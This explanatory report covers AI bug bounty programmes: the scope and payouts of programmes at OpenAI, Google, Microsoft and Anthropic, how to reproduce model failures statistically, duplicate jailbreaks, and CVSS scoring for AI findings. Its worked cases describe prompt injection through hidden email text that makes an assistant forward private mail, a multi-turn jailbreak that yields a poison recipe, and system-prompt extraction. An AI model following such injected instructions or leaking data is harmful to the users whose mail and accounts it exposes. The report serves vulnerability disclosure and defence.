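| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Refused as a jailbreak | Unlikely; no obvious discrete fix |
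| Anthropic public bounty | Probably accepted if the report shows a weakness in the product's code | Refused; goes to the separate email address | Refused; goes to the separate email address |
| OpenAI and Anthropic biology programmes | Refused | Refused; one poison recipe is neither universal nor a biological threat | Refused |

Anthropic's entry for finding A is the least certain because the company's rules don't mention prompt injection and exclude "issues related to model content and responses". A researcher would have a better chance reporting that the assistant can send mail without the user's approval than reporting that the model followed a stranger's instructions.

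Finding B could be in scope at Microsoft if the recipe is hard to find elsewhere. OpenAI could pay $50,000 for it if the same conversational trick also got the model to answer most of a set of questions about biological weapons.

Only Microsoft has an entry that fits finding C, though some smaller companies also invite such reports. Piao and colleagues note that the travel company Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. A company can therefore ask for this kind of evidence and tell people how to collect it.

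### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

A company's standing instructions to its model, usually called the system prompt, often include things users aren't supposed to see. Researchers have become good at getting models to repeat the instructions. Companies disagree about whether this matters.

Microsoft still doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whatever the prompt contains and however the attacker obtains it. This is an exception to its own method. In the same table, Microsoft rates extracting another user's confidential input as Important, and the heading of the data confidentiality column mentions system prompts as well as user input.

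Google's 2023 criteria accepted the extraction of a hidden prompt if it contained sensitive information. Its new categories don't name prompts, so such a report would presumably have to qualify as a leak. OpenAI's safety bounty doesn't mention system prompts either, but it accepts vulnerabilities that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, which could well include a confidential prompt. OpenAI also wants reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. VulnCheck went further and gave the leak in REMS a CVE number.

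Microsoft's rule is defensible because nobody can guarantee that a model's instructions will stay secret. If Microsoft treated every leak as a vulnerability, developers might think the system prompt was a safe place for passwords.

But developers sometimes put secrets there anyway, and Microsoft's red team has found that an agent's instructions can show an attacker which tools to exploit. Microsoft could rate these disclosures as it rates other information, by how confidential the contents are. An instruction to be polite would then rate Low, and a prompt containing a password would rate Important. This would be more consistent than ignoring both, and Microsoft wouldn't have to pay for reports rated Low.

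### What the companies pay

The top payments vary widely, even within one company.

| Programme | What earns the top payment | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI biology programme | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic biology programme | A new universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
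| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | A severe, consistently reproducible problem, with recommended remedies | $7,500 |

OpenAI raised its top security payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026, OpenAI kept that maximum and raised the payments below it. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000. OpenAI also pays bonuses for high-quality reports and to researchers who keep submitting them.

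SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, published when that bounty opened, gives the $7,500 limit for safety reports. The November increase was for security reports, so an exceptional security finding can earn more than 13 times as much as the best safety finding, before bonuses. The $30,000 for an ordinary critical vulnerability is a fairer comparison, but it is still four times the safety limit. The safety researcher also has to suggest remedies to earn the full amount.

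This gap matters most for finding A. Google pays up to $15,000 for an attack that takes sensitive data out of a flagship product, including the main Workspace applications. OpenAI would pay at most half that if it handled the report under its safety bounty. A researcher who can show that someone's private mail leaked therefore has good reason to ask OpenAI to treat the report as a security problem.

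OpenAI pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical security bugs, so its prices don't show that it cares less about safety in general than about security. They do favour problems with a clear test and a potentially disastrous result. Harms spread across many users, as in finding C, have neither, and none of these programmes lists a price for them.

Google's single table is closer to common practice. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, and 20 used the same prices for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, often because the company considered its AI products core assets. Four paid less. None of the 33 paid more for an AI vulnerability than for the most serious conventional one.

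### The rules at 264 companies

These four companies have unusually detailed rules. To see what the rest of the industry does, Piao and colleagues narrowed the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products to 264 companies. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts. They found a policy or at least a contact for 168 companies, and nothing for the other 96.

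Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages about AI into themes and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then sorted the rest. The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the rules, starting in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. The record ends in August 2025, before Google opened its new programme and OpenAI launched its safety bounty.

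Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies have rules for reports about AI. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29 just add AI products or attacks to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel.

The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies, whose policies don't address AI. These companies may still accept an AI report that meets their ordinary conditions. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's own form offers AI categories, so a researcher can select prompt injection without knowing whether the company wants such reports.

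The remaining 103 companies are labelled "restrictive", which is slightly misleading because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. One of those seven, the bank Nubank, describes its refusal as temporary. The researchers found no reporting channel at the other 96, and many of these may never have considered whether to accept AI reports. Only 8 per cent of companies that build models had no channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms.

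Harmful or insecure output is the most frequent exclusion, with twelve policies ruling it out and ten accepting reports of it. The policies that mention jailbreaks or hallucinations are more consistent. Eight exclude jailbreaks and three accept them, while six exclude hallucinations and one accepts them. Ten policies accept reports of prompt injection and four exclude them. Nine accept reports of unauthorised access to data, and none exclude them.

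The numbers are small, and part of the pattern comes from wording. An attack that makes an assistant forward private mail could appear as "prompt injection" in one policy and "data access" in another. Still, the results match the rules at the four large companies. A researcher's report is more likely to be accepted if it describes what an attacker could do to someone else than if it describes how she tricked the model.

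Companies don't always explain their exclusions. Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave, and the most common, given by eight companies, was that the report showed too little impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five, including Meta, said researchers' findings couldn't be reproduced consistently, and four said the risk was low. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem, although the difficulty of patching started much of the academic debate.

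## Proving a finding when the model's answers vary

Some companies refuse AI reports because nobody can repeat the results consistently, and this is a real difficulty. Suppose the person who reports finding A, the email that makes an assistant forward private mail, sends a screenshot of the assistant doing it. An engineer at the company puts the same hidden text in a test mailbox, asks for a summary, and gets an ordinary one. The report may be wrong, or the engineer may have been unlucky or have tested something slightly different from what the reporter used.

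### What a screenshot leaves out

The simplest explanation for varying answers is chance, because the model picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) links inconsistent refusals to the random seed, which is the starting point for the random choices, and the temperature, which determines how much those choices vary. People who use a finished product usually can't set either.

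The model may also have changed since the reporter took her screenshot. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, warn that even closely related models can respond differently to the same request. Tuning differs between products and over time, so a problem may disappear and later come back. The company may give the assistant different standing instructions for different customers, and the reporter can't see which applied to her.

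Long conversations are even harder to repeat. The user in finding B got her poison recipe in small steps, and each of the model's answers depended on the earlier ones. An engineer who types her messages in the same order will probably get a different first answer, and after ten turns he is having a different conversation. A screenshot of the last turn omits the earlier turns and any failed attempts, so he can't tell whether she succeeded on her first try or her three-hundredth.

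Google ran into these problems in the first year of its AI bounty. By December 2024 it had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid out over $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across all Google's bounties, but the AI reports were harder to check than ordinary ones. Brown, a security engineer, and Jaycox, a policy lawyer, write that even a good report with a clear video was sometimes not enough. When staff failed to reproduce a problem, they couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, whether the report was mistaken, or whether the problem "just happens about once every hundred times".

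Google planned to look for safe ways to collect the technical details that staff need to repeat a result. Privacy is a serious obstacle because the most useful record for explaining finding A is a log of someone's mail.

### How long to keep trying

Staff can at least work out how many tries they need to observe a rare problem. If a behaviour has probability p on each try, the chance that it never appears in n tries is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

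| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 20 tries | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

An engineer who tries an attack 20 times without success can be confident that it works less than half the time, but has little reason to say that it never works.

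The formula holds only if the tries are independent. They aren't if something the engineer has overlooked, such as a different set of standing instructions, blocks the attack every time. Even a thousand tries would then fail, so he should compare his setup with the reporter's before running hundreds.

One genuine success shows that the success rate is above zero. For finding A, a single success in the company's own logs should be enough to open a case, because the assistant should never forward private mail to a stranger. The rate matters more when the company decides how urgent the case is.

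Finding C needs a different calculation because the evidence is a gap between two sets of answers. Suppose the assistant gets 18 of 300 requests wrong for one group and 36 of 300 wrong for the other. If the true error rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance in about one test in 100. With 20 requests per group, the same error rates would produce roughly one mistake for the first group and two for the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even the larger test is weak evidence if the reporter compared ten pairs of groups and submitted only the pair with the widest gap.

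### OpenAI's 50 per cent rule

For one type of finding, OpenAI has a rule that makes most of this checking unnecessary. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts an attack in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent only if the attack works "at least 50% of the time". OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the figure, but it clearly helps triage, because an engineer who tries an attack with that success rate five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once.

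The announcement doesn't give a number of tries, and the number makes a large difference. If the reporter of finding A succeeds 10 times in 20, a true rate anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent could plausibly explain it. To show that the true rate is above 50 per cent at the 5 per cent level, a common standard in statistics, she needs 15 successes in 20. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, she would get 15 or more successes 2.1 per cent of the time, but 14 or more 5.8 per cent of the time, which is just over the limit. Five successes in five would also be enough (3.1 per cent), as long as she chose the number of tries before she started. The calculation doesn't hold if she can keep going until the results look good.

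A test this strict would reject many attacks that meet the rule. An attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent has only about one chance in eight of reaching 15 successes in 20 tries. With 100 tries, the reporter would need 59 successes, which the same attack would reach about six times in ten. OpenAI may not intend a test this formal, and its staff would presumably accept 10 successes in 20.

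The rule applies only to hijacks. OpenAI states no minimum rate for other harmful actions by its agents, and it accepts reports of them if the harm is plausible and material. A report that an agent deletes a user's files once in 200 tasks, with no attacker involved, could therefore qualify, even though a report that a stranger's email makes the agent delete them one time in three would not.

### Rare failures at scale

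An attack can be useful to an attacker even if it works less than half the time. A stranger who sends the hidden text to 1,000 users, with a success rate of 2 per cent, can expect to receive mail from about 20 of them. If the rate is 10 per cent, sending 22 emails to the same person gives a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are easier to notice and may all fail for the same reason, but emails cost almost nothing to send. Repetition is even easier for the user in finding B, who can ask again in her own account as often as she likes.

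Scale also matters when there is no attacker. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour the "elicitation probability". They found that this probability is small for many queries, often below 1 per cent. A model that refuses a request almost every time will occasionally answer it usefully.

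If n queries elicit a failure with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate rate for each query. Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so a failure that never appears in testing can be almost certain to occur after release.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They estimated the probability p that each query would elicit the failure, converted it to a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the ten highest scores. Among the riskiest queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend this line to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set.

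Tests of the method used requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but the forecasts are still far more informative than a test in which nothing went wrong. They also assume that people don't change their approach when the model refuses, but real attackers do. A company could use the method on variants of a prompt that someone has reported. Outsiders would find it harder, because the version that needs less computation relies on the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which products often don't show.

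OpenAI could keep its 50 per cent success threshold for quick decisions and still accept hijacks that succeed less often if reporters supply a log of their attempts. The fixed threshold doesn't account for how much harm a hijack does. A 2 per cent success rate is trivial if the agent only writes a rude summary, but serious if one success empties a mailbox.

### How the OLMo judges handled evidence

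The DEF CON exercise of August 2024 is the best public example of people filing and judging statistical evidence about a model. Most of the 495 participants who tested OLMo used a web page made by Dreadnode, a security start-up. They collected prompts and answers and argued in writing that these contradicted OLMo's documentation. Their reports then went to the bounty platform Bugcrowd, where the judges could ask for more evidence. Participants could also write a program to run the tests and submit the results in a standard format from the UK AI Safety Institute.

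The software recorded every prompt and answer. McGregor and colleagues explain that this prevented participants from misrepresenting the model by submitting only its failures. In several cases the judges checked samples of the data and found that the samples didn't support the participant's argument. A company that receives a screenshot by email has no such record unless it can find the conversation in its own logs.

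The participants had no way to label each answer as, say, safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. The automatic scoring tools confused people more than they helped. McGregor and colleagues think a labelling tool would have improved the process more than any other change. With one, a judge could have seen that, for example, 34 of 50 answers had been labelled unsafe, and then disagreed with particular labels.

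The rules affected what people sent in, as one security engineer's experience shows. He started with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The $50 prizes for single examples kept him interested, but he was frustrated again when the judges stopped awarding them for jailbreaks. After several discussions with the judges, he put together evidence of systematic failures. He won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". In total he received $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the judges paid out.

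McGregor and colleagues conclude that companies should ask for systematic failures but keep some limited reward for single examples. They also suggest publishing successful reports as models for others. The engineer learned to make a statistical argument within two days, which is encouraging, but he could talk to the judges in person, and few companies could offer that to everyone who fills in a web form.

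### When two prompts are one flaw

Many of the OLMo reports involved the same mechanism. OLMo was paired with WildGuard, a program that filters out harmful requests and answers. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected the two more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal. The participants had no way of knowing this and saw only that their own jailbreaks worked.

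The CVE Program counts problems as separate flaws only if a maker can fix them independently. Under that test, all the jailbreaks that a guaranteed refusal would have stopped were one flaw, even if their wording differed.

Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty partly because duplicates were hard to identify. It pays the first person who reports a bug, and according to Brown and Jaycox it was hard to write rules for deciding whether two jailbreaks were the same. Google's other two reasons were that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess, and that any model may have infinitely many of them, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible. In late 2024 Google planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop objective ways of classifying their impact and recognising duplicates, but it still excludes jailbreaks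 from the bounty.

The CVE test is harder to apply to AI because the answer depends on which fix the company chooses. Suppose one person submits finding A, which uses white text in an email, and another gets the same result with hidden text in a calendar invitation. If the company makes the assistant ask before it sends anything, that fix stops both attacks, and the two reports count as one flaw. If the company instead strips white text out of emails, the calendar attack still works, and the reports count as two flaws.

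A company can check whether several reports share a cause by grouping those with the same suspected cause, fixing the flaw in the first, and then rerunning the attacks from the others. Any attack that still works needs its own entry. The CVE rules already allow a CNA to split or merge numbers later.

Bounties are less flexible because a company can't easily take back a payment. If it pays for every prompt, people will mass-produce paraphrases, much as they did for OLMo's $50 prizes. But if it pays only for the first example of a technique, people have little reason to report that the technique still works after the fix. Paying for variants only when they get past a fix would largely avoid both problems.

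### What counts as fixed

With React2Shell, upgrading removed the faulty code, and anyone could check the version number. The email company could stop the email reported in finding A by blocking that exact text, stripping out white text, training the model to ignore instructions in emails, or having ordinary software hold every outgoing message until the user approves it. Only the last limits what the assistant can do once a stranger's text has misled it. The others leave the attacker free to look for new wording.

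A company that reruns only the original prompt can't tell these fixes apart. It also needs to test variants that the people who wrote the fix haven't seen, such as prompts hidden in other places or written in other languages. An approval step is easier to test because ordinary code enforces it the same way every time. However, Microsoft's red team found that testers could wear users down until they approved dangerous actions.

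Random variation in a model's answers makes a fix harder to prove than a flaw. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and the company changes nothing, there is still a 37 per cent chance that 100 new tries will all fail. After 20 failures in a row, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent at the same confidence level, the company needs 299 failures in a row.

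Many fixes will lower an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. A fix that cuts the success rate of finding A from 60 to 5 per cent is a real improvement and would take the attack below OpenAI's threshold. Yet an attacker who sent 45 emails would still have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the report as "fixed", the next person to find the same weakness may be told that it is already known and too unreliable to count.

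In software security, the CVE Program lets a CNA treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, with either a new number or the existing one. That works if incomplete fixes are exceptions, but they are normal for prompt injection, and a new number after each attempt would soon fill the list with versions of one problem. Google's standard for abuse risks, protection against exploitation at scale, is more realistic. A company that follows it should publish the attack's success rate before and after the change, with the number of tries, and describe the problem as reduced. It should also keep the test and rerun it after every model update, since Google's staff have seen such problems come back.

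### The flood of AI-written reports

This testing takes time, and the people who check reports had less time for it in 2026. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and called the vast majority of them invalid, as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The pause doesn't cover Google's AI bounty, and the company has promised an update in early 2027.

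Google had already warned in March about AI-generated reports of trivial or non-existent bugs, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* adds that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding bugs in widely used open-source software, also paused new submissions because of AI-generated reports.

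These floods mostly concerned ordinary software, where an engineer can often test a claim by running it once. False reports about a model's behaviour take more work to refute. If a real attack works 1 per cent of the time, the engineer can stop at the first success, after 100 tries on average. An invented attack never succeeds, so the engineer has to run 299 tries to dismiss it with 95 per cent confidence. Someone with a chatbot can invent a plausible report in a minute. A programme that accepted claims of rare bad behaviour without evidence would soon be unable to check the real ones.

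Bug bounty programs have responded by asking for more proof and shorter reports. GitHub wants a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with evidence, a statement of what an attacker could achieve, and a working proof of concept. It welcomes AI-assisted research as long as the researcher has checked the result. Google's Chrome program now prefers reports that contain only a reproducer (something that triggers the bug) and the files needed to check it. Researchers told SecurityWeek that the program has also cut some rewards by 90%. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and helps engineers see when someone can exploit it.

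These demands suit AI findings if companies adjust them slightly. An attack that works one time in ten will usually fail when an engineer first runs the reproducer, so the report has to include the number of tries and successes. The company can then repeat the test automatically. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. A few hundred runs against a test mailbox would probably cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

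Some of the new, stricter rules exclude AI findings for other reasons. GitHub holds the user responsible for a prompt injection if the user chose to give the hostile content to an AI tool. That is defensible when a programmer asks a tool to analyse a stranger's code, but it would be harsh on the users of an email assistant, who don't choose who writes to them.

Programmes can also reduce the number of bad reports by favouring people with a good record. In July GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme with higher payments and faster replies for researchers who consistently send in strong reports. McGregor and colleagues also recommend filtering by reputation, which would probably remove most of the invented reports. But researchers earn these reputations by finding software bugs. The DEF CON participant who showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice had a background in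 policy research and testing neural networks, and someone who notices unequal answers like those in finding C may never have reported a bug before.

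## Scoring AI findings with CVSS

Once the email company has reproduced finding A, the hidden text that makes its assistant forward private mail, it has to decide how urgent the finding is relative to the rest of its queue. In software security, that decision often starts with a CVSS score from 0 to 10. Customers who compare products by CVSS score will expect one for finding A too, whether or not the scale suits it.

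### The eight metrics

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, bases the version 3.1 score on eight metrics. For each metric, an analyst picks one of a few answers, and nearly every answer has a fixed weight.

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close does the attacker have to be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
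| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if the scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Does anyone else have to do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the damage reach something under separate access control? | Unchanged or changed; this decides which formula applies |
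| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each is lost? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four weights measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The last three measure the damage:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the scope is unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is Impact + Exploitability. If the scope changes, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and the base score is 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability). In both cases, the analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0 regardless of Exploitability.

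React2Shell's Exploitability (3.89) and Impact (6.05) add up to 9.94. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.7, which CVSS caps at the maximum score of 10.0. FIRST rates scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 to 10.0 as Critical.

The constants in the CVSS formula come from expert opinion. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until its scores matched those levels to within half a point. The formula therefore summarises what specialists thought about software and hardware vulnerabilities some years before chat assistants became common.

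### Finding A scores 6.5, or perhaps 9.3

Several CVSS metrics for finding A are easy to score. The stranger attacks over the network and needs no account. Confidentiality loss is high because he gets private correspondence and can choose what to ask for. Nothing stops working, so availability is unaffected. User interaction is required because the user has to ask for a summary.

Suppose also that complexity is low, the scope is unchanged and integrity is unaffected. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Their sum, 6.43, rounds up to 6.5, which is a Medium severity score. But an analyst could reasonably choose different values for several of these metrics.

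| Change to the first reading | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | Medium |
| High complexity, because the attack often fails | 5.3 | Medium |
| Low loss of integrity, because the assistant sends mail the user didn't write | 7.1 | High |
| Changed scope, because another company runs the mailbox | 7.4 | High |
| No user interaction, because the assistant summarises new mail automatically | 7.5 | High |
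| Integrity, scope and user interaction all changed as above | 9.3 | Critical |

The changes to scope and user interaction reflect differences between products, so the scores should differ. Attack complexity and integrity are harder to score because two analysts could disagree about them when scoring the same assistant.

Attack Complexity is awkward to score for AI findings. FIRST defines it as low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high if the attacker can't succeed at will. An injection that works 60 per cent of the time fits neither description well. Low seems the better score, because the attacker can expect to succeed within a few tries, though high seems better if the injection works only 1 per cent of the time. FIRST doesn't specify a success rate that separates the two.

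### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) solves part of this problem. Attack complexity now covers only the security measures an attacker must get around, and explicitly excludes the number of attempts. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. FIRST's example is a race condition, a bug that an attacker can exploit only if the timing is right, so he may have to try several times. A model's random choice of words has much the same effect. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works 60 per cent of the time gets the same value as one that works 1 per cent of the time.

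Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into passive and active. Asking for a summary of the morning's mail is passive, because the user does nothing unusual. If the company changed the assistant to ask before sending, clicking "yes" would be active. The score can therefore reflect this confirmation step, the most useful fix for finding A, even if some users approve the message anyway.

CVSS 4.0 removes the Scope metric. Analysts instead rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other affected systems. This should settle most disagreements about who runs the mailbox.

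Version 4.0 drops two of version 3.1's optional adjustments, one for whether a fix existed and one for how confident people were in the report, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, FIRST's summary of the changes. This is unhelpful for AI. The adjustments were small (an unconfirmed report lost 8 per cent of its score), but they let analysts record that a fix was only temporary or that nobody could reproduce the problem.

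### Whose confidentiality does a jailbreak break?

In finding B, a user working in her own account gets instructions for making a poison. This doesn't breach confidentiality, because no customer's secrets are exposed and the recipe, though the developer wanted to withhold it, isn't the developer's private information. Integrity, which FIRST defines as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", doesn't fit well either, since the recipe may be accurate and no file has changed. Availability is unaffected because the service keeps running. With all three impacts rated "none", the score is 0.

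An analyst who thinks that bypassing a safeguard must count as an impact can choose other values. Rating the loss of integrity as low gives a score of 4.3. Rating the loss of confidentiality as low and the loss of integrity as high gives 7.1. These scores reflect only how loosely the analyst interpreted the definitions.

The score would also be the same for a deadly recipe and a useless one. FIRST lists "life or property threatened" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. Version 4.0 lets the affected systems include human safety, but analysts should count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve. A hacked medical device can meet that requirement because it can injure a patient directly, but a recipe harms nobody until someone makes the poison and uses it. Version 4.0 also has a separate safety metric, but it is supplemental and doesn't affect the score.

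Finding C, in which one group of users gets worse answers, has no attacker, so the questions about the attacker's position, privileges and difficulties can't be answered. Someone could still fill in the form by choosing the easiest possible attack and a low loss of integrity, since one group gets less accurate information. The result is 5.3, the same as finding A with high complexity. The score would be the same whether the assistant had a hundred customers or a hundred million, because FIRST also leaves out the number of customers, which is a large part of what matters for finding C.

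### Fifty-six attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS 3.1 and three other scoring systems on 56 published attacks. They chose eight attacks from each of seven types: jailbreaks that use access to the model's internals, jailbreaks that don't, prompt injections, altered inputs that cause wrong answers, data extraction, membership inference, and poisoning or backdoors.

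Mansour Bahar and Wazan used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity as scorers, averaged their answers and checked the reasoning. They first tried the method on nine old CVEs with official scores, and the CVSS answers matched exactly for seven. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may have seen the official scores in training, whereas nobody had scored the new attacks.

The human checks also influenced the results. GPT-4o at first classified the first group of jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality. It changed its answer after the researchers asked whether the attacks targeted integrity "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings". That is a leading question about a disputed point, since people disagree about whether a jailbreak harms integrity.

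The scores separated the attacks poorly. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and availability was "none" for all 56. The eight altered-input attacks received only two scores, 7.5 and 5.9, depending on complexity. The 16 data-extraction and membership-inference attacks also received only two, 8.6 and 6.8.

The other systems did no better. DREAD averages five ratings, each out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and most ratings hardly varied within a type. The OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact, which includes damage to finances and reputation. Its ten-point scales produced a little more variety. SSVC uses a decision tree to determine how soon a maker should act. It put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent class, "Immediate", so a triage team would still have to decide which of them to handle first.

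Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models. They want new metrics for effects such as misinformation and biased output, more levels for each metric, and a way to include attack success rates.

The paper's conclusion about impact is convincing, but low variation is weak evidence for it. Nearly all these attacks work over a network, so "network" is the correct value even if it doesn't help rank them. Four of the paper's CVSS scores are also wrong. Two jailbreaks with a changed scope and only a low loss of confidentiality appear as 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8. A third appears as 5.4 but should be 3.7, and a fourth appears as 7.1 but should be 7.5. With these corrections, the jailbreaks that don't need access to the model's internals range from 3.7 to 8.2, so CVSS separates them somewhat better than the paper suggests.

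Disagreement between the scorers is a more serious problem. For one jailbreak, the three models' answers produced scores of 8.7, 7.4 and 5.9. The models differed on half of the metrics (complexity, user interaction, scope and confidentiality). Averaging produced a plausible-looking score of 7.5, which none of the three had given.

### Scoring a whole system

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue that CVSS works better if analysts score complete attack routes through a system instead of isolated attacks on a model. Their example is a healthcare assistant that reads patients' records and uses outside tools. An attacker might want to interfere with treatment, leak records or block staff from accessing them.

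Each step in an attack route gets its exploitability score from a comparable CVE. Where the attacker has a choice of steps, the score of the easiest counts, and where he has to complete several, the score of the hardest counts. The impact score is added only once, at the end. For example, to interfere with treatment by prompt injection, an attacker first has to control what reaches the model, perhaps by infecting a user's computer, and then inject the prompt. Both steps score 3.89, and adding 3.60 for a high loss of integrity gives 7.5.

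Many of the other routes also score about 7.5 because, as with the 56 attacks that scored alike, the attacker usually works over a network with little difficulty and each goal involves one high loss. The scores differ once the company adds defences. Protecting all the ways of reaching the prompt lowers the route's exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62, which would bring the score down to 5.3. Guarding only against the injection lowers exploitability to 2.22, for a score of 5.9.

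This helps a company compare defences, but the reductions are assumptions. For instance, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that cleaning up the text of a prompt raises attack complexity from low to high, but they didn't test how many injections still get through.

They also list behaviour that version 3.1 has no direct way to express:

- cost amplification, in which an attacker floods a service with prompts that are expensive to answer
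- agents and tools that keep calling each other in a loop
- effects that arise because several customers share the same running model, such as one customer's data reaching another through a shared cache

Analysts have to approximate these with the existing metrics, so different problems end up with similar scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi expect version 4.0 to do better but haven't rescored their routes with it. Version 4.0 probably won't solve the cost problem, because FIRST still lists monetary losses as out of scope. If the service slows down, that counts as a loss of availability, but if it keeps running and the company receives an enormous bill, the score doesn't count the bill.

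### OWASP's scoring system for AI

OWASP is developing an alternative called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the current version, which focuses on AI agents, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS combines four inputs: the CVSS 4.0 base score of a published CVE, an Agentic AI Risk Score, a multiplier for the threat, and a factor for the protections in place. The factors in the Agentic AI Risk Score include how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. The result, like a CVSS score, is a number from 0 to 10.

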